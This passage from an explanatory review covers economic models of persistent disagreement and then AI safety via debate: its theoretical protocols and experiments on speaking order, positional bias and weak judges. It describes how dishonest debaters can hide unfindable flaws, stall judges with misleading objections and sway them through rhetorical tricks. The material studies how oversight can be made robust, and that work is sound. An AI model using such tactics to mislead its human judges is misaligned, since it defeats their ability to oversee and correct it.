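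Che and Kartik's results suggest that a side in a deadlocked debate may have more evidence than people who disagree less. They find that an adviser whose opinion differs more from the decision maker's has a stronger incentive to acquire information, partly to persuade, but reveals less of what they learn. A deadlock between well-informed sides may therefore be a good place for a judge to look for evidence.

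The judge can also learn from what the groups agree on. In the first version of the flood debate, they agree about walls because group C has no reason to mislead anyone about them. A judge with time to investigate only one question can accept that agreement and investigate drains.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Disagreement could also fall along a single line because people reason badly. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, study people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. If Anna persuades Ben and Ben then repeats her view to her, she treats it as new support. This error gives well-connected people more influence than the accuracy of their information justifies. DeMarzo and colleagues show that it also makes opinions on many issues converge to a single left-right spectrum.

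The flood groups can illustrate this too. Suppose everyone is honest, but groups A and C listen only to group B and not to each other. In each round, A and C put a weight of two thirds on their own position and one third on B's, while B takes the average of all three. They use the same weights every round, although what they hear increasingly consists of their own earlier opinions. After one round, the positions are:

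| | Walls (£ million) | Drains (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 1.7 |
| Group B | 5 | 4 |
| Group C | 6 | 6.3 |

These points are on a line, since each step from one group to the next adds 1 for walls and about 2.3 for drains. They line up because averaging reduces some differences faster than others. B's distance from the midpoint between A and C disappears at once, while the gap between A and C shrinks by only a third per round because they never hear each other directly. With most other weights, the positions would approach a line more gradually.

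The groups then keep moving towards each other and finally agree on 5 and 4. Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, point out that beliefs in DeMarzo and colleagues' model eventually converge, though double counting biases the result. In Spector's one-dimensional case, the disagreement remains and people stop communicating. Left-right divisions that last for decades therefore seem to fit Spector's account better, unless new disagreements keep replacing the old ones.

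### Lines that form without a debate

Other explanations don't require people to persuade each other. In *Why the Political World is Flat*, McMurray (2023) studies elections in which voters have a common interest and policy has several dimensions. Candidates can take opposing positions in various directions, but in the only stable equilibrium they bundle issues that are logically related. If candidates always bundle issues this way, the same single dimension will keep appearing.

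*Voter Ideology* starts with voters whose true preferences on economic and social issues are independent. They have to discover these preferences, and can choose what to learn about and how much. When two parties offer different bundles of policies, the preferences voters discover lie on a diagonal line between left and right, because a voter choosing between two parties has little reason to learn more than which one is closer to their own views.

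Both models also produce one-dimensional politics, so observing it is only weak evidence for Spector's model. More specific evidence would be that people believe their opponents on side issues but not on the main one, and that they stop discussing the main issue while they still have something to say about it.

### Honest people who still disagree

Sethi and Yildiz show that disagreement can last even if nobody lies or hides anything. In their model, people announce their best estimates, update them after hearing everyone else's, and repeat this indefinitely. But they may not know each other's *priors*, the beliefs each person had before receiving any private evidence.

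Two people with the same prior and the same evidence can disagree after an honest exchange if each is wrong about the other's prior. In one example, both have a prior estimate of 1 and evidence that points to 1, so both announce 1. However, the first expected the second to have a prior of 2, and the second expected the first to have a prior of 0. The first person reasons that if the other started at 2 and now says 1, their evidence was probably lower than 1, and so lowers their own estimate to 0.8. The second person makes the opposite inference and raises theirs to 1.2.

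Further rounds don't help, because each person can already calculate what the other will say next. If they had shared their evidence directly, or known each other's priors, both would have stayed at 1.

Sethi and Yildiz prove that knowing each other's priors reduces disagreement on average, though not always, since people may discover that they started far apart. They also find that when priors are correlated, people's reactions to each other gradually reveal their priors, and all the evidence eventually comes out. When priors are independent and a fixed amount of information is spread over many people, communication fails almost completely, and the final differences are about as large as if nobody had received any information.

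This model doesn't explain why disagreement would fall along a single line, because its participants estimate only one number. It does suggest that a judge should ask the parties for their evidence and reasoning as well as their conclusions.

People may also stop listening because they dislike the other side. Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026) study two groups whose members conform to their own group, reject the other group's views and listen to a media outlet that may be biased (*Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*). They identify conditions under which this causes lasting disagreement, and find that providing or censoring information can either help or backfire. Letting people check a claim should help if they discount it because the speaker has a motive to exaggerate, but it may help less if they reject a view because of who holds it.

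*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) considers a more ordinary obstacle to agreement, the disruption of changing one's mind. Its debaters want beliefs that are both true and stable. An uncooperative debater might refuse to engage, or might needlessly make others revise their positions repeatedly. When each debater does what is best for themselves, they can all end up further from their goals, including the shared goal of finding the truth.

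### Evidence that pushes people apart

Danenberg studies people who see the same public evidence, understand it the same way and update rationally. They can still move further apart on every issue at once if the evidence shows that the right answers on different issues are correlated.

In Danenberg's main example, L leans liberal and H leans conservative, and both are unsure which economic policy and which immigration policy are best. They then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but nothing about which. Their probabilities change as follows:

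| Best policies | L before | L after | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both liberal | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal on the economy only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both conservative | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

L's confidence in the liberal economic policy rises from 62.5% to 75%, while H's falls from 37.5% to 25%. The same happens with immigration. Each person's opinion on one issue now supports their opinion on the other. With two issues and two options for each, this is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can cause lasting polarization on both.

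Such evidence can divide people only so far. In the example, L and H both lower their probability that at least one conservative policy is best, L from 62.5% to 25% and H from 87.5% to 75%. Danenberg proves that no public evidence can push two rational people apart on every combination of issues of this kind.

The second version of the flood debate had a similar result. When group A's studies established that walls should get 1 more than drains, the gap between A and B on walls fell from 6 to 4, but their gap on drains rose from 2 to 4. Group B had wanted much more for walls than for drains, so it could match the finding only by lowering its figure for walls and raising its figure for drains. Credible communication can therefore settle one question while increasing disagreement about another.

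Danenberg doesn't explain how people learn that issues are aligned, but cites Spector's model as one in which rational learning produces both alignment and polarization. L and H discover that the right answers go together. Someone who notices only that their opponents' opinions go together has learned much less, because those opinions may reflect whom people believed, which issues the parties bundled, or how often people heard the same argument.

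## Do formal models of AI debate favour true answers when the judge sees little?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two systems see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner. The systems choose which answers to defend, and both can give the same one. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

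### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The first debater, Alice, states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and the second debater, Bob, picks that half. Alice splits it again, and so on. After about 40 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and tested one number instead of a trillion.

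Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length (*polynomial* growth), however long the computation takes. For each such problem, there is a judge who needs only polynomial time and reaches the right answer when both sides debate optimally.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes, and that the judge applies a suitable rule without error. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the theorem as an analogy and leave experiments to test whether debate works with people and real AI systems.

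"AI safety via debate" also reports a small test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. Two debaters took turns revealing them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. The honest debater won 90.4% of the time when speaking second and 87.4% when speaking first. When the liar didn't have to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater's win rates fell to 81.5% and 67.4%. Making both sides commit to an answer therefore reduced the advantage of speaking second from 14 percentage points to 3.

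Irving and colleagues suggest removing the effect of order by having the debaters speak at the same time, holding each debate in both orders, or giving one side extra points, as in the game of Go.

### Answering, then arguing

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debates in which the judge can take in only part of the relevant information. The debaters first choose their answers at the same time, then take turns arguing. Because the game is zero-sum and both debaters hear every argument, they can work out in advance how the arguing would end for any two answers and choose their answers accordingly.

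In the version that Kovařík and Carey call *feature debate*, the world is a long list of features, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each debater reveals N features, one at a time. They don't lie, because the other debater could point out the lie and the judge can check one feature. The judge then works out the average answer over all the worlds that fit what the debaters have revealed. If this estimate is e and the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, debater 1 receives

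|e − a₂| − |e − a₁|

and debater 2 receives the opposite. Each debater therefore wants to be closer than the other to the judge's final estimate.

This judge ignores how the debaters chose what to reveal, which matters a great deal in the five-room dispute. If the tenant shows a clean room and the landlord a dirty one, the majority depends on the three unseen rooms, so the judge gives each side a 1/2 chance of being right. That happens in 30 of the 32 possible combinations of clean and dirty rooms. From the same two photographs, a judge using the best persuasion rule decides correctly in 29 of the 32.

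In feature debate, the judge cannot learn from what the debaters omit, so the debaters need enough time to reveal the facts themselves. Kovařík and Carey prove that if each debater can reveal N features, the true answer wins when it depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal them all alone. If it depends on N + 1 features, the average error can be 1/2, no better than always answering "50%".

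### Three switches and a lamp

Some questions let the last speaker control the result. Suppose a lamp is on if an odd number of its three switches are up. Each switch is up with probability 10%, independently of the others. In fact all three are up, so the lamp is on, but the judge can't see it. As the judge sees more switches, the estimate swings back and forth:

| Switches the judge has seen, all up | Estimated probability that the lamp is on |
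|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| One | 82% |
| Two | 10% |
| Three | 100% |

Each debater can show one switch or something irrelevant. If the debater who wants a high estimate speaks last, they show a switch only if the other debater hasn't, so the estimate ends at 82%. If the debater who wants a low estimate speaks last, the other debater's best move is to show something irrelevant. The last speaker then does the same, and the estimate stays at 24.4%.

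Kovařík and Carey choose who argues first at random, which makes the contest fair but not accurate. In the lamp example, any answer from 24.4% to 82% is equally good for a debater on average, although the true answer is 100%. When two debaters give different answers in this range, whoever argues second gains the difference between the two answers.

If reversing the order changes the final estimate, the judge can treat that as a warning sign. Here the estimate moves by 58 percentage points, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong by 29 points or more. But an estimate that is the same in both orders may still be inaccurate. In the five-room version, for example, the judge's estimate is 1/2 whoever speaks first.

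Questions can also be unfair to one side. Suppose the judge must decide whether all five rooms were clean, they were, and each side can show four photographs. The tenant shows four clean rooms, the landlord shows nothing relevant, and the judge is left with a probability of 1/2 that all five were clean. A judge who expected the landlord to show any dirty room would have concluded that they all were. Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling, in which a debater uses up the judge's patience by raising a misleading objection that takes several arguments to answer.

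### Questions that suit a short debate

Feature debate works better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, one report counts 4 to 1 against it, and five others each count 2 to 1 in its favour. Together they make the odds 8 to 1 in favour, a probability of 89%. If each debater can present only one report, the judge ends at 33%, because the strongest report is against the claim. With a limit of three reports each, the judge ends at 67%, and with a limit of five, at 89%. Speaking order makes no difference, because no report changes the force of another.

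The judge can also get close to the truth early if most features matter little. Kovařík and Carey consider debates in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. Each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. Their proof implies that the error is at most 11% of the largest possible variation in the answer after 15 rounds, and less than 0.1% after 91. Either debater can guarantee these bounds alone by revealing the most important digits first.

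### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which of Alice's figures is wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but finding its factors may take far more computing than either has. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which.

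This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Barnes described in 2020. It would arise in the five-room dispute if the landlord knew that the tenant had listed a dirty room but not which one. The claim-and-refute procedure, which otherwise makes no mistakes, would then sometimes fail.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater, Alice, first writes out her whole argument. The other debater, Bob, then points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to work through the argument, even against a liar with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

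Another version allows for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and must decide whether one is badly flawed. She states the probability that a person would say it is, perhaps 75%. She and Bob each contribute to a random number that settles how the review treats the study, so neither can steer the result. Alice then moves on to the next step. Bob can stop her at any point. If he does, the judge asks several people about the disputed step, and Alice wins if their answers are close enough to her figure. If Bob never stops her, her conclusion stands.

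The honest side wins at least 60% of such debates, and repeating the debate raises this share. The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of how much small errors in individual judgements can change the conclusion.

These guarantees assume that a person could, in principle, have checked the whole written argument. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are right. The first assumption removes much of the original proposal's appeal, because all trillion cases in the prime count would have to be written down.

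### How little the judge has to read

Pointing to one step saves the judge a lot of reading. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits (binary digits) the judge must read. Suppose Alice writes down the result of each of about a million elementary operations. Bob gives the address of a wrong result, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads the address, the result there and the two inputs it should follow from, 23 bits in total.

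More generally, for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Changing which debater opens alters this minimum by at most one bit. Unlike the parties in the five-room dispute, these debaters can write as much as they like, and only the judge's reading is limited. But the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of flaws that nobody can find.

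Judges can also be limited in memory. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) proves that debate can settle every problem solvable in polynomial time, even if the judge has the same fixed amount of memory however long the question is. The judge needs only a fixed number of private coin tosses and can make the chance of accepting a false claim as small as desired.

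### Letting the first debater choose what to dispute

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that follow only one path through an argument, but change who chooses the path. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to debate next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

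Alice earns points if she is right about whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and more if his error is large. During the debate, the judge measures this error by comparing Bob's estimate for a claim with his later estimates for its parts. At the end, a person judges the last claim directly.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. She therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

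An honest Alice also needs protection, because Bob could assign low probabilities to true claims. If he does, he must either keep doing so until a person judges the last claim or contradict his earlier estimates. In either case, Alice gains more than she has lost, because the stakes rise each round.

This works only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Without this condition, Bob could hide a large error in the main claim behind tiny errors in many subclaims. Alice must also know the answers to all her subclaims.

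In a debate of depth d, an honest Alice who meets these conditions can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on almost every question. Against any strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob, needing only moderately more computing than hers, that limits her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + a small error.

Alice therefore does best by answering almost all questions correctly. The limit holds even for unstable arguments, so a lack of stability can make an honest Alice lose but doesn't help a dishonest one. (The July 2026 version of the work corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.)

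The guarantee concerns Alice's average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. It also requires Bob to adapt to a strategy Alice has already settled on, which may be hard to arrange when both are learning at once.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now says which of them are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on it.

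For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of finding one of her errors. If Alice said that only 50 papers supported the claim, she might be wrong about just one, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2%. Under a strict enough limit on sensitivity, she would lose for relying on such a narrow majority.

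Suppose an argument has three levels, each claim splits into 99 subclaims, and the chance of picking a false subclaim at each level is at least one in four. One debate then exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 200 times raises this minimum to about 96% and takes 200 human judgements. The full argument could contain 99³ = 970,299 final claims.

In general, the number of repetitions grows roughly as ρᵈ. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only collect people's judgements and has no information about how they reach them. For each question, each side's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other side does. But an honest Alice still needs to find an argument that isn't fragile, which is difficult for mathematical proofs because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof.

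### How these debates differ from the five-room dispute

| Debate | Can the debaters lie? | Who has to prove something? | What limits the judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rooms, speaking in turn | No | The second speaker, who needs a winning reply | Two arguments in total |
| Feature debate | No | Neither side in particular | The number of features, and no inference from omissions |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Yes | Bob, who must find a wrong step | How many steps people can judge |
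| Prover-estimator debate | Yes | Alice, who must show that Bob's estimates are wrong | People judge only the last claim |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Yes | Alice must give a robust argument, then Bob must expose a false subclaim | One human judgement per debate |

Like the tenant's list of three rooms, most statements in the last three protocols are cheap talk that the other side can challenge.

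The burden of proof affects which side the remaining mistakes hurt. In the best five-room debates, at least two of the three mistakes favour the opener. Prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol are instead likely to fail an opener who is right but has only a fragile argument. Erring against the opener is safer if accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one.

Glazer and Rubinstein limit how much the debaters can say, while the AI protocols mainly limit how much people have to judge. A program can store a million-step argument and pass one step to a person, but a judge at an ordinary hearing can't keep track of an argument that long without help. The AI protocols therefore don't show that two short arguments are enough for a judge to reach the true answer.

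### When the debaters don't know the judge's rule

The five-room dispute and most theories of AI debate assume that the debaters know how the judge will decide. In training, AI systems have to learn this from verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who know only a set of rules the judge might follow and never see the true answers. In some cases, opposed debaters never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments whose verdicts will reveal the most about the judge's rule, instead of trying to win each debate.

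Wrong verdicts can also do lasting damage. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt, k wrong labels need only add slightly more than k mistakes when k is large. Lechner and colleagues show that in learning from debate, k wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to d × k, where d can be any constant above 1. An AI system trained this way could therefore be wrong much more often than its human judge.

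## What happens when AI debaters speak in turn and not at the same time?

In experiments with language models, a debate usually lasts several rounds, and each debater writes one short argument per round, so even in simultaneous debates the debaters can answer each other from the second round on. In sequential debates, the second debater can also answer the opener's new argument within the same round, and has the last word. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used simultaneous debates, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared the two formats.

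Kenton and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argue both sides of questions with two possible answers. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones. The questions came from nine collections, 128 from each, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic puzzles. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between debates where the debaters spoke in turn and debates where they spoke at the same time.

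An effect could still have gone unnoticed in some of the collections. With 128 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two formats is roughly 10 percentage points, while the best sequential and simultaneous rules in the five-room dispute differ by only about 5 points. But a difference of that size would probably have shown up across all nine collections combined.

### An advantage for the second speaker

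In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested both turn-by-turn and simultaneous debate with four debaters: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. The 145 questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. These questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment measures who wins but not whether the judge is right.

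Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, two on every question. If speaking second made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than that. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, perhaps because o3 won 76% of those debates, so speaking order could change fewer of the results.

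The format also affected the ranking of the models. Carro and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, a system used in chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

| Debater | Rating in simultaneous debates | Rating in sequential debates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +111 | +108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +13 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −35 | −60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88 | −54 |

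When the debaters speak in turn, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash swap places in the ranking, while the top two places stay the same. GPT-4o's expected win rate against Gemini falls from 58% under the simultaneous ratings to 49% under the sequential ones, which is a near tie.

The second speaker's advantage may not come entirely from speaking second, because the opener also chose which side to defend. Before each sequential debate, Carro and colleagues described to the opener a judge whose outlook clashed with the opener's beliefs. Openers often took the side they expected that judge to like, which left the other side to the second speaker. The real judge didn't have that outlook, but it had strong preferences of its own, and on average gave 86% of its verdicts on a question to the same side, whichever models were arguing. The debaters were also more persuasive when defending what they believed.

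Suppose openers took the judge's preferred side in only 40% of debates, and that side won 86% of the time regardless of who defended it. The second speaker would then win 57% of debates even if order had no effect. Over 290 debates, that would be about 166 wins, a statistically significant result. An experiment that assigned sides at random could show how much of the advantage comes from speaking second.

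### Why only simultaneous arguments can swap places

AI judges often have *positional bias*, a tendency to favour the argument that comes first or last on the page, regardless of what it says. In a simultaneous debate, researchers can cancel this bias by showing the judge the same arguments in both orders. Suppose a judge would side with Alice 60% of the time on the merits, but is 10 percentage points more likely to choose whoever comes second on the page. Alice then wins 50% of the time when her arguments come first and 70% when they come second, which averages to the correct 60%.

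When debaters argue simultaneously, the transcript makes sense with a round's arguments in either order, because neither debater has seen the other's argument from that round. In a sequential debate, Bob's argument answers the one Alice has just made. If his came first, he would be rebutting something the judge had not yet read.

Carro and colleagues instead reran each sequential debate with the other model opening. This is fairer to the two models, but it produces new arguments, and in each debate the debater who replies last also comes last on the page. The second speaker might win because hearing the opening helped them answer it better, as it helps the landlord in the five-room dispute, or because the judge favours the last thing it reads. The sequential results alone can't separate these explanations. Researchers could estimate the second effect by measuring how much the same judge favours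 the later text in simultaneous debates.

The order of arguments can have a large effect on an AI judge's decision. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI judges decided legal disputes after reading arguments from both parties. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge, and in 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without any arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common answer 97% of the time, so chance variation explains little of the 18%.

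Khan and colleagues found much stronger positional bias in less capable judges, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and suggest that these models may be guessing. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side the prompt put second in its list of possible winners.

Kenton and colleagues also found positional bias, and more of it in debates than in the other procedures they tested. Holding each debate in both orders doubles the number of debates but gave about the same average accuracy as choosing the order at random, so they recommend random order. Random order cancels the bias only on average, so any one verdict may still depend on which argument came first. This matters if a developer uses each verdict to reward or penalise a debater in training.

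### When people are the judges

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found the opposite order effect with human judges. They recruited 369 people who had not read the detective story being debated. Each person read one debate and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The debaters took turns describing the case, then accusing their suspect, then rebutting each other.

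When the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, 63% of the judges were right, compared with 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues had altered most of the debates to test rhetorical tricks such as padding and needless jargon. In the unaltered debates, which 72 people judged, the gap was wider, at 75% versus 32%.

The opening speaker in these debates was the first to describe the case to a listener who knew nothing about it. The listener's early impressions may have outweighed the advantage of speaking last.

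However, the evidence for an order effect is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the same speaking order in every debate about a given story. The accuser of the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Some stories were much easier than others. Among people who explained their verdicts, 72%, 66%, 51% and 29% were right on the four stories. Depending on how these stories are paired, the two pairs differ in average accuracy by 8, 14 or 29 points. A 22-point gap could therefore come largely from which stories had the right side going first. Running every story in both orders would solve this problem.

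The result on rhetorical tricks is more secure, because Liu and colleagues gave the tricks to each side in every story. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them. Only 30% of the judges who saw an altered debate could tell which side was using the tricks. Those judges were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% against 63%), but they were no better at identifying the culprit.

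### What later rebuttals add

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the value of rebuttals by leaving them out. In the full debate, one model, the proposer, answers a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second model, the critic, reads the answer and says whether it is correct and why. The two then argue further, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the version without rebuttals, the judge sees only the answer and the critic's first message.

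They used 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five pairings of debaters with a weaker judge. Their score averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. In one pairing, the debaters were copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B and the judge was the smaller Qwen3.5-35B:

| What the judge sees | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.66 |
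| The answer and the proposer's defence of it | 0.69 |
| The answer and the critic's first message | 0.85 |
| The full debate | 0.83 |

In this pairing and two others, full debate scored 14 to 16 points higher (out of 100) than hearing only the proposer. In all three, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. In the other two pairings, neither version of debate helped.

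So nearly all the benefit came from one message, which was itself a reply because the critic had read the answer before writing it. This suggests that the first reply is valuable and further replies add little. The result fits the five-room dispute, where the listener gains from a single reply to a single opening.

Longer debates sometimes misled the judge. Elasky and colleagues looked at programming cases where both debaters said the answer was correct, and the judge agreed after the short version but not after the full debate. The judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and relied on those rather than on the debaters. With simpler instructions for the judge, the full debate scored 0.85, the same as the short version.

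Other experiments also found little benefit from extra rounds of debate. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues found that more rounds helped a judge questioning a single adviser, but not one watching a debate.

Rebuttals may still be useful in training. In the damages case, the mere possibility of a final rebuttal kept the defendant from disputing an honest claim. A debater trained on many verdicts might likewise write a more careful opening if its opponent could reply. Elasky and colleagues prompted their models to debate but did not train them on the results, so their experiment could not detect this effect.

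### Who benefits from hearing a debate

People may benefit more from debate than weaker AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people and several AI judges on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate about them, then chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous debates because of their earlier finding about second speakers, so this experiment doesn't test order.

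| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 reading a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvements for people who read a debate and for GPT-5.2 are both statistically significant, though GPT-5.2's is smaller. Claude Sonnet 4's decline is just short of the usual threshold for significance. Debate brought no comparable gain in most of the other settings with AI judges.

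The gain for people looks larger partly because those who read a debate started 10 points behind those who questioned an adviser. They finished 9 points ahead, which better measures how much more the debate helped. The two AI judges in the table already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps an AI judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said instead of testing it.

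A more capable judge may also benefit less from debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the advantage of debate over hearing only the proposer fell from 14 points to about 3. The score for debate barely changed, but the new judge did much better when it heard only the proposer.

A very weak judge may be unable to follow an argument between two experts. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

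Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem when they read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. The judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's case, but the judge didn't make use of the rebuttal.

### Models that talk until they agree

Researchers also use "debate" for a procedure in which several AI models discuss a question, revise their answers and then vote or stop when they agree. There is no outside judge, and no model has to defend a particular side. Speaking order matters here because the models can adopt each other's answers.

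Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one strong model in a group with two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority's final answer became the group's answer. Xu and colleagues tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions. When the strong and weak models gave different answers on their own and the group chose one of those two, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

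Xu and colleagues call this *first-speaker bias*. Majority pressure may explain part of it, since a strong model that speaks last has to answer two copies of a weaker model, which have probably already agreed with each other.

Their other results support the conformity explanation. When they told a strong model that spoke last to be less agreeable, the group chose that model's answer about 10 points more often, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When they told it to be more agreeable, the group chose its answer 11 points less often, and accuracy fell by 5 points.

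Whether a model seems stubborn can depend on the debate format. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, asked three models to assign blame in 1,000 personal disputes from Reddit. When two models answered at the same time and then reconsidered, GPT-4.1 changed its original verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 readily went along with the verdicts it had just read, more so than Claude.

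Order doesn't always affect how quickly AI debaters converge. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), three models forecast the effect of 20 events on inflation. Their forecasts converged about equally whether the models saw messages from the current round or only from the previous one.

First-speaker bias in these groups is compatible with the second speaker's advantage in front of a judge. Carro and colleagues told the debaters in their 2025 experiment never to concede, so the first speaker could not win over the second. In that setting, speaking order can affect the result only through the arguments the debaters choose or how the judge reads them.

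### What the theory predicts and the experiments leave open

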